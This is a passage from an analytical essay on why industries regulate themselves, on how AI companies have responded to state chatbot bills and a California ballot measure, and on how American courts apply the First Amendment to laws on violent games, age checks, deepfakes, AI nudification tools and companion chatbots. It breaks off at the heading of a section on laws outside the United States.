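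The number of firms matters too. The loss of 3 applies to ten firms contributing equally to the 30-point drop in risk. With only three firms, each would account for 10 points, and a defector would gain 8 instead of 15. The initial threat matters even more. If the probability of a statute started at only 0.05, a code could save each firm at most 5, and no firm would pay 10 for it.

The example assumes that a code makes legislation less likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The record outside experiments is mixed. Many state legislators dropped their music-labelling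 bills after record companies introduced a uniform label, but about a dozen states restricted crime and horror comics despite the 1954 code.

The experiments also suggest that if a modest programme satisfies the public, a code can last for years while doing little to protect anyone.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and websites

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a modest code can be enough to prevent a law. Organising for a law takes consumers time and money, so firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the remaining improvement is not worth the effort. Maxwell and colleagues tested one part of this theory on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more when membership grew. This supports the idea that firms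 respond to a threat, though growing membership could also reflect other pressures, such as customers who prefer cleaner companies.

A threat can persuade an industry to write a code without making its members obey it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines Responsible Care, which the American chemical manufacturers' association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The association required all of its members, about 180 companies, to adopt more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling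 short.

King and Lenox compared each plant's reported emissions with the emissions expected for its size and branch of the industry. The companies that joined were on average dirtier than comparable non-members. Between 1990 and 1996 they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse, but an analysis that compared each company with itself over time also found no benefit. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer tell a careful company from a careless one.

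King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspected plants and could pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which it did twice. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They conclude that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it. The comparison cannot show that the penalties made the difference, because the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition. Still, the chemical association seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Responsible Care now requires third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*.

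Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021), in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, looked at films, video games, broadcasting, airline reservation systems and several internet companies. They concluded that firms regulate themselves when the threat of legislation is credible and the cost of restraint is manageable. It also helps if the industry has few firms, with similar business models, that act together. They call their sample small and exploratory. Because they chose industries that had all faced a threat of government intervention, their cases cannot show how often industries restrain themselves without such a threat.

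One of those cases shows how quickly a gatekeeper can change a firm's behaviour. In 2018 Congress made it easier to sue websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, and Pornhub hired more moderators. In December 2020 The New York Times reported that the site still carried many videos of rape and child abuse. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. Within about a week Pornhub had restricted uploads to verified users and removed almost 9 million of its 13.5 million videos. Senators also introduced a bill after the article appeared, which may have contributed, but Pornhub acted long before Congress could have passed it.

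Cusumano and colleagues add that firms find it easier to cooperate when they agree on what to remove. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos after European officials threatened to legislate. Companies have never managed the same with hate speech, because they cannot agree on a definition. AI developers similarly all prohibit sexual images of children but disagree about how affectionate a chatbot should be. A fingerprint database is also less useful for AI images, because a newly generated picture matches nothing in it.

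### The conditions applied to AI

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, which should make a common code easier. But AI companies sell different products. A general assistant loses little business by refusing romantic role-play with teenagers, whereas a companion app may lose much of its business. If compliance cost such an app 40 in the worked example, it would be better off outside the code even if every competitor joined, because the code saves it only 30. Small apps also have less reputation to protect than OpenAI or Google. The chemical industry was also divided between a few famous companies and many obscure ones.

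The threat of legislation is credible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, along with three federal proposals. By June, eleven states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). But once a state has passed a law, a voluntary code can only discourage stricter amendments there or help persuade other states to wait.

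Individual companies have restrained themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI barred minors from their chatbots amid lawsuits and proposed laws. A lawsuit gives a company a stronger reason to act than the threat of a law does, because it names that company, which then cannot leave the restraint to its competitors.

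App stores and card networks can impose penalties well above any gain from breaking the industry's rules, at least on small apps that depend on them. But Google has a conflict of interest because it both runs an app store and sells a chatbot. Console makers, who also sell games, dealt with the same conflict by leaving ratings to a separate board.

Outside auditing has been the weakest of the conditions. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and developing ways to identify AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by 2024. The commitments set no penalties, and no independent body checked compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%,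 but the average was 53%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, protecting its parameters well while saying little about how. But outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that does nothing, which is the "smoke screen" that King and Lenox described.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws requiring the state to write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety of AI models, and to keep a registry of auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit. Anthropic supported both measures, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks of* (2026). Independent auditors would make defection from self-regulation easier to detect, but a regulator, court or gatekeeper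 would still have to act on their findings.

### Antitrust law and federal preemption

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to punish one another. King and Lenox mention this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. The American broadcasters' trade association had a code that set standards for programmes and limits on advertising. In 1979 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit over the advertising limits, arguing that they kept the price of airtime high. A federal judge held one of the limits illegal in 1982. The association settled and then abandoned the whole code, including the programme standards, which the government had not challenged.

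A gatekeeper that acts alone faces less antitrust risk than competitors that act together. When Apple requires an adult rating for companion apps, it is setting terms for its own store. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to offer companion features to teenagers, competitors would be agreeing to limit a product. A court might well accept their reasons, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives each company a reason not to join. Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law, because American courts generally exempt joint petitions to government from antitrust liability. Companies that want a rule to bind their rivals therefore have a legal reason to ask legislators for it instead of writing a code.

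Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, weakens the threat of state legislation that keeps firms following a code. Suppose firms in the worked example think there is a 60% chance that Congress will cancel any state statute without replacing it. The code's expected benefit falls from 30 to 12, just above its cost of 10. A defector now expects to lose only 1.2 through the higher risk of legislation, so the penalty for defecting must exceed 16.8 to deter it. If the chance of preemption is more than two-thirds, the code is not worth having. If Congress were instead expected to set a strict national rule, firms would have a reason to adopt a code to influence Congress.

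In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered officials to identify burdensome state AI laws and to propose a national law that would override them but leave child-safety protections alone. If Congress follows that approach, companies will still have reason to restrain chatbots that talk to children, but less reason to accept voluntary limits on other outputs.

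Companies often favour a national standard. Ambrose, of ITIF, argues that nearly 100 different state bills could produce a patchwork that is expensive to follow and does little for children. Ambrose is right about the expense, especially for small developers. But a national standard would remove it only by replacing the state laws, so whether children end up better or worse protected depends on how strict the standard is.

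### Google and the state chatbot bills

A company can also reduce what a law would cost it, rather than the chance that the law passes. If a firm in the worked example could get an exemption that cut its cost from 100 to 40, its expected loss would fall from 50 to 20, the same reduction as under the code. The firm would not have to restrain itself, and no competitor could undermine the arrangement by defecting.

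Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. They closely resembled a new Oregon law that requires chatbots to tell users they are not human and to follow safety rules on suicide, but they differed from it in similar ways. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could cover popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also restricted who could sue, with the strictest allowing only the state's attorney general, and narrowly defined when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Arizona's extra protections for minors, for example, applied only to account holders, so a child using a chatbot without an account would not get them.

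Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in writing them. The bills resemble Oregon's law, but this is weak evidence of Google's involvement because legislators often copy other states. The exemptions the bills share are more suggestive, because Oregon's law did not contain them. In September, an NPR investigation (McQue, 2026, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*) reported that technology companies were trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

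By June, four of the six states (Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska) were on Eichen and Leong's list of states with chatbot laws. The exemptions may not have survived, since Colorado legislators were discussing amendments to remove them and Nebraska's bill had seemed likely to die in committee.

There is a good case for letting companies help draft rules, because they know what their systems can detect and what a rule would require in practice. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, warned that Hawaii's bill could force companies to verify every user's age or collect more user data, which legislators might not have intended. Ambrose also recommends precise definitions with exemptions. A law about emotional companions should probably exempt an airline's customer-service bot, because few people will confide in it.

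The exemption in these bills is not based on that reasoning, however, because it depends on where the company puts the chatbot rather than on what the chatbot does. A teenager could have the same conversation with a chatbot in a separate app and with one inside a social network, but only the one in the separate app would have to comply. Legislators could instead exempt chatbots that handle a narrow task and cannot sustain a personal conversation, which would exempt the airline's chatbot but still cover Meta's.

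The limits on lawsuits are harder to judge. Companies have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, replied that an attorney general may lack the staff or money to enforce the law. If so, the law resembles an industry code that no gatekeeper enforces. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak bills would let legislators believe they had solved the problem. The experiments on voluntary programmes make that plausible, although they tested the effect of companies' promises rather than of weak laws.

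### The California ballot proposal

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the bill and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with new restrictions. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Both measures contained a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail.

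On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use technology to identify children and to give parents controls, and it would prohibit chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with minors. It would also require independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. As written, the proposal had the outside checks that the White House commitments lacked. An online encyclopedia entry, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, lists OpenAI as the campaign committee's only funder as of April, with a $10 million pledge.

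LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child-safety groups objected that the measure would shield companies from accountability. In March a coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC (2026) argued that the protections were too narrow, that families would find it harder to sue, and that a company should not write the rules for harms it is accused of causing. At least seven families were then suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospital stays. The objection about lawsuits was especially strong because this was a ballot measure, and California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved law unless the law itself allows it.

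Later that month, James Steyer, chief executive of Common Sense Media, endorsed a new bill from three legislators (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI*, 2026). The dispute ended with a law that the legislature passed and Newsom signed on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, although companies could face legal liability if they fail to act on signs of self-harm.

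Within a year, OpenAI moved from opposing a strict bill to supporting a law with real obligations. It may have come to believe the rules were needed, or decided that some law was inevitable and wanted to help shape it. A law also binds competitors, so a company that already intends to protect teenagers has less reason to fear losing them to a less strict rival. Whatever the reason, the threat of a stricter measure probably improved the result. OpenAI's first proposal largely restated existing law, and the company accepted more obligations only after a rival measure, organised critics and a new bill had made that proposal hard to sustain.

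## Content laws in American courts

The threat of a law puts little pressure on an industry if courts are likely to strike the law down. American courts often strike down laws that restrict content, because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has rejected laws against violent magazines and games, but has let states keep some sexual material from minors. Judges now have to decide which of these precedents fits an AI-generated image or a conversation with a chatbot.

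### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

How hard a speech law is to defend depends on what it restricts and why. Justice Clarence Thomas set out three standards in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about pornography websites. A law that targets protected speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny and must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that burdens speech without targeting its content, such as a noise limit on loudspeakers, faces intermediate scrutiny and must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that restricts only unprotected speech needs just a rational basis and nearly always survives.

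The unprotected categories are narrow and include obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, child sexual abuse images and speech that forms part of a crime. Legislators cannot add to them simply by finding that another kind of speech does more harm than good. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused to add depictions of animal cruelty, because Americans had long banned the cruelty but not pictures of it.

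The standard of review often decides the case when research is inconclusive. Courts applying rational-basis review let legislators act on a reasonable guess that a product harms children, but under strict scrutiny an unresolved scientific dispute counts against the state.

### From crime magazines to virtual images

New York once made it a crime to distribute publications that massed stories of "bloodshed and lust" in a way that incited violence. The state convicted a bookseller, Murray Winters, over a magazine of true crime stories. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law was too vague for a seller to tell how much bloodshed it allowed. The Court also refused to give entertainment less protection than news or politics, because it is hard to draw a line between them.

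The decision made it harder to ban comics. As Justia's *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011) recounts, Governor Thomas Dewey of New York vetoed a ban on selling certain comics to minors because he thought it unconstitutional under *Winters*. Dewey's successor signed the state's 1955 comics laws. In *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (1959), the California Supreme Court struck down a county ban on selling crime comics to under-18s. The county had not shown that the comics posed a clear and present danger, and the ban's exemptions drew arbitrary lines between similar publications.

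Courts treated sexual material differently. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shop owner who had sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. The magazines were legal for adults, but the Court allowed the state to use a broader definition of obscenity for minors. Because obscenity is unprotected, New York did not have to prove that such magazines harmed minors, as long as it was not irrational for the legislature to believe they did.

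Unlike shop assistants, websites in the 1990s could not easily tell children from adults. Congress had made it a crime to send or display "indecent" material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Most noncommercial speakers could not afford to check ages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), so the law would have suppressed speech among adults. Congress then passed a narrower law for commercial sites, but in 2004 the Court held that it was probably unconstitutional too, because filtering software on a family's computer was less restrictive and possibly more effective.

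*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is the older case closest to AI images. Congress had banned sexual pictures that appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones. The government argued that such pictures encouraged abusers and made it harder to prosecute people who had real ones. The Court found the link to abuse too indirect, and held that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Child sexual abuse images are unprotected mainly because making them injures a child, and a wholly virtual image has no such victim. Nobody had challenged a separate ban on altered photographs of identifiable children, so the Court left it in place, noting that those pictures do affect real children. An AI "nude" made from a classmate's photograph therefore falls outside the ruling's main reasoning. Obscene images also remain illegal to distribute, even if they depict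 no real person.

### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

California's 2005 law prohibited selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the packaging. Violators could be fined up to $1,000. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, but only if the games also met three conditions adapted from obscenity law. A game had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offend community standards of what was suitable for them, and lack serious value for them. Parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles could still give a child such a game.

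Industry groups sued before the law took effect, and it never did. The Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in June 2011, but only five of the seven justices in the majority agreed on the main reasons.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for those five. Games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, so the First Amendment protects them. California had copied the formula from *Ginsberg*, but obscenity covers only sexual material. To treat violence the same way, the state would have needed to show a long American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. Scalia found no such tradition, and pointed out that in the Grimms' tales doves peck out the eyes of Cinderella's stepsisters, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

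Scalia also listed earlier campaigns against dime novels, films, radio dramas and comics. Opponents of AI rules often cite this history, but he used it more carefully than most. He had to show only that the country had no settled tradition of restricting violent stories for the young, not that the earlier fears were mistaken, so he avoided the selection problem in arguments from past panics. His account is still somewhat one-sided. He mentioned that Congress declined to restrict comics and that Dewey vetoed a ban, but omitted the dozen or so states that did pass restrictions. Those laws were of doubtful validity and may not amount to a tradition, but they are evidence that legislators once thought they could restrict such stories.

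Because no exception applied, California's law had to pass strict scrutiny. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and relied mainly on disputed research by Craig Anderson and other psychologists. Scalia thought this research showed at best a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. Anderson had also testified that violent television had effects of about the same size, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even a picture of a gun.

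California had not restricted any of those, which made the law "wildly underinclusive" in Scalia's view. He also thought it made little sense to let an aunt give a child one of the games if they were so dangerous. The law also covered too much, because it applied to children whose parents did not object to the games. Most of the parents who did object could rely on the industry's ratings. Shops had still failed 20% of the government's checks on sales to minors in 2009, but Scalia compared this with a study in which about 18% of retailers illegally sold alcohol to minors.

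The ruling left open whether violent games are harmful. Scalia accepted that they might present a problem, but held that California had not proved enough to restrict speech. A state could have better evidence about another product, but it would also have to explain why it left similar products alone.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was vague. He argued that Americans have some shared sense of what sexual material is unsuitable for minors, but not of what makes an interest in violence "deviant" when so much popular entertainment includes killing. The law also did not distinguish between a small child and a 17-year-old.

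In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, Justice Alito thought the majority was too confident that video games were like earlier media. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, had said interactivity was not new because children had long read choose-your-own-adventure books, but Alito replied that those books offer very few choices. He asked readers to compare someone reading about the axe murder in *Crime and Punishment* with a player who sees a lifelike victim, decides to kill her, swings the axe with his own arms and hears her cry. Alito wanted judges to leave legislators room to find out whether the second experience was more harmful, which he did not claim to know.

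His argument is stronger for chatbots than it was for games, because a chatbot can respond to what a particular child has just confided, while a game's designers write its possible events in advance. But this difference helps a state only if the state can show that it causes harm, and trials of chatbots have so far found little effect on the average adult user.

Alito and Justice Stephen Breyer warned that the industry might enforce its ratings less strictly once the threat of legislation was gone. But in the government's 2012 survey, shops refused teenagers as often as they had just before the ruling. One survey cannot rule out a slower decline, but retailers evidently had other reasons to keep checking ages.

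The two dissenters disagreed with each other as well as with the majority. Thomas argued that the generation that wrote the First Amendment gave parents almost absolute authority over their children, including what they read. He concluded that freedom of speech never included a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Scalia answered that on this theory a state could make it a crime to admit a teenager to a political rally or a church without a parent's written consent.

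Breyer accepted strict scrutiny but thought California's law satisfied it, because the law stopped nobody from playing a game and children could still get one with a parent's help. He admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which psychologists were right, and would have deferred to the legislature and to the medical associations that had warned about violent games. He also found it odd that a state could forbid selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but could not forbid selling him a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman unless she is also topless.

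That objection is hard to answer as policy, but the majority answers it on legal grounds. The Court has recognised an exception for sexual material and not for violence, and it will not create one for violence because the comparison looks strange. Scalia and Breyer disagree about the research mainly over who should lose when it is uncertain.

### Age checks after *Paxton*

A 2023 Texas law requires a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The penalty is up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get access. Pornography companies objected that adults would have to identify themselves to see lawful material. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 by six votes to three, although precedent had given the companies a strong case.

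Thomas, now writing for the majority, reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is the ordinary way to enforce that limit, as with alcohol. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it had to survive only intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, Texas did not have to prove that filtering software would work less well than age checks. Thomas said the federal laws that had failed in 1997 and 2004 were different because they effectively banned lawful adult speech.

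Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She thought the law plainly restricted speech because of its content and so required strict scrutiny, though she allowed that the law might survive it. Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites* that her analysis ended with the words "Case closed". Kagan worried that adults would avoid a website if they had to give it a record of their identity and viewing habits, which it might sell or lose to hackers.

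*Paxton* did not overrule *Brown*. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes age checks, reads the decision as covering only certain sexual material. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the reasoning extends further, since obscenity is the only category for which the Court has let legislators set different standards for adults and minors. The Texas law would also be awkward to apply to a general chatbot, which has no fixed stock of material against which to measure the law's one-third threshold.

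Some lower courts nevertheless allowed much broader age rules in 2026. On 4 June the federal appeals court for Texas ruled that, while the case continued, the state could enforce a law requiring proof of age to download a phone app, and indicated that the state would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). The law also covers apps without sexual content, so it goes well beyond what the Supreme Court approved.

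Two weeks later, the Sixth Circuit decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before letting anyone under 16 open an account. A trial judge had blocked the law at the request of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X. The appeals court reversed that decision 2–1.

In the lead opinion, Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny because he found that the law treated companies differently according to their content, partly by exempting comment sections on established news sites. Unusually, he concluded that the law survived this test. He gave two main reasons why *Brown* did not control the case. California had kept particular content from children, whereas Ohio let children see anything on a platform once a parent agreed. Ohio also had better evidence, including a Surgeon General's report that linked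 social media to depression and poor body image.

Both distinctions are open to question. A teenager whose parent refuses consent loses access to everything on the platform, a larger loss than one violent game. Clay also acknowledged that much of the evidence showed only correlation, which was one of Scalia's complaints about the research on games. Clay's best point is that Ohio was worried about endless scrolling, notifications and contact with strangers, which can do harm whatever a post is about.

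The opinion is also weaker as precedent than the result suggests, because Judge Alice Batchelder agreed only with the outcome. By Clay's account, she thought the court should not reach the main speech question because NetChoice had not met the requirements for challenging the whole law at once. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), such a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The conclusion that Ohio's law survives strict scrutiny is therefore one judge's view. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, criticised the ruling and called it an unusual setback for NetChoice, which had won a similar case in June.

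### Election deepfakes

Laws on election deepfakes restrict political speech, which courts protect most strongly. California prohibited people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label in lettering as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, noting that the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The same judge struck the law down in August 2025.

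The closest Supreme Court precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which threw out a conviction for lying about a military medal. The justices in the majority refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. They thought the government could usually answer a lie with the truth, for instance by publishing a list of medal winners. That remedy works less well for a fake recording released the night before a vote. But a state can pass a narrower law, such as one that punishes false information about when and where to vote.

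A court issued an injunction against Montana's election deepfake law in September 2026. Minnesota's law has lasted longer. It punishes anyone who spreads a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the spreader knows or should know that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The operative text appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

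In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the state's ban on political deepfakes during a lawsuit. One of the plaintiffs, a state legislator, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A refusal based on delay does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Newsday reported that X has also sued, arguing that the law conflicts with the First Amendment and with a 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

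### Sexual images of real people

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether authentic or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

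The criminal part has fairly strong support in case law. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Minnesota's upheld its state's law even under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020), because the law protected privacy, required intent and exempted matters such as news reporting. The analogy to fake pictures is imperfect because they reveal no private facts, but a realistic fake can damage a reputation much as defamation does.

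The removal duty is easier to challenge. A platform has two days to judge a complaint and faces government enforcement if it wrongly leaves an image up, but no penalty under the Act for wrongly taking one down. It therefore has a reason to delete an image before deciding whether the complaint is valid. Someone could exploit this to suppress a lawful picture, such as a news photograph or a political cartoon.

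Most deepfake laws apply only when somebody shares an image, but Minnesota went further and regulated the tool to try to prevent the image from being made. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original does not show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company could owe $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue for damages, as MPR News (2026) reported before the law took effect.

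In late July xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real people on X, sued to block the law. The company conceded that the state has a compelling interest in stopping AI-generated sexual images, according to a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Its lawyers object to the law's means, arguing that it could cover some consensual images and hold a provider responsible for what users make even when the provider has safeguards, as eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* explains.

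The complaint includes an AI picture that President Trump posted of himself and members of his cabinet in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. News From The States reports xAI's argument that the men's bare chests might count as "intimate parts". A court could probably read the law more sensibly. xAI's objection about safeguards is more serious. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if the bookseller did not know what was in it, because sellers would then stock only what they had read. Under Minnesota's law, a thousand unlawful images could cost an AI company $500 million, so a cautious company might similarly refuse every request to edit a photograph of someone at a beach.

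The comparison is limited because a bookseller does not write the books, while xAI trains the system that produces the image and decides how to filter it. The law also exempts tools that require technical or artistic skill, so it does not cover ordinary photo editing.

No court has yet resolved these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September, partly because he thought xAI had waited too long to ask. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), but he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification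 Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The same court had refused to block the state's election law in February because of delay. Since the October order gave no explanation, it is unclear whether the judges doubted the nudification law itself or simply thought xAI had acted quickly enough.

### Chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide and refer at-risk users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

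These duties resemble different precedents, so one could fail while the others survive:

| Duty | Closest precedent | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is an AI | *Zauderer* (1985), on factual notices in advertising | Lenient, if the notice is factual and not too burdensome |
| Keep obscene-for-minors images from minors | *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* | Rational basis or intermediate |
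| Keep lawful romantic talk from minors | *Brown* | Strict |

The rule on suicide is the hardest to classify. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide because it covered too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide. A law that punished a company whenever its chatbot encouraged suicide might face the same objection. SB 243 is easier to defend because it mainly requires the company to have a procedure and follow it. California's stricter September 2026 law imposes liability for failing to act on signs of self-harm, so courts may have to examine more closely what a chatbot wrote and what the company should have done.

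The CHATBOT Act is still a proposal in Congress. Another federal bill, the GUARD Act of October 2025, would require age checks and bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. *Paxton* makes the age checks easier to defend where the content is sexual. It is less useful for defending a ban on companions that discuss homework or grief, because a court could treat those conversations as speech that the government considers unsuitable for the young. In that case, Congress would need stronger evidence of harm to minors than researchers have produced.

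### Protected speech or product design

All of this assumes that AI outputs are speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that these outputs usually deserve First Amendment protection, even though a model has no rights of its own. People who ask a model for a satirical poem are using it to speak, as they might use a word processor. Readers also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on that right when it struck down a limit on communist propaganda mailed from abroad, without asking whether the foreign authors had any First Amendment rights. Developers also make editorial choices when they train a model to avoid some subjects or adopt a certain tone.

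The argument about developers is the weakest of these because a developer cannot know what its model will write for a particular person. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform hands its decisions about posts to an AI system. Even if no human has, users and readers still have their own claims.

States reply that they are regulating a product. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* describes the state's law as a way to stop "the tools that allow these terrible images to proliferate". Clay's opinion in the Ohio case supports this approach, since he relied on the effects of features such as notifications, not on the ideas children might encounter.

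A rule labeled "design" may still regulate content, because a chatbot's main feature is what it says. It helps to ask whether a regulator would have to read the conversation to know if a company had complied. To enforce a ban on sending notifications to children after midnight, the regulator would need only the time and the user's age. A ban on telling a child "I love you" would require it to read the words and judge their meaning, so that rule looks much more like California's law on games. A limit on how long a chatbot remembers personal disclosures falls between the two, because it applies to a product feature but requires someone to decide which disclosures are personal.

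## Content and access laws outside the United States

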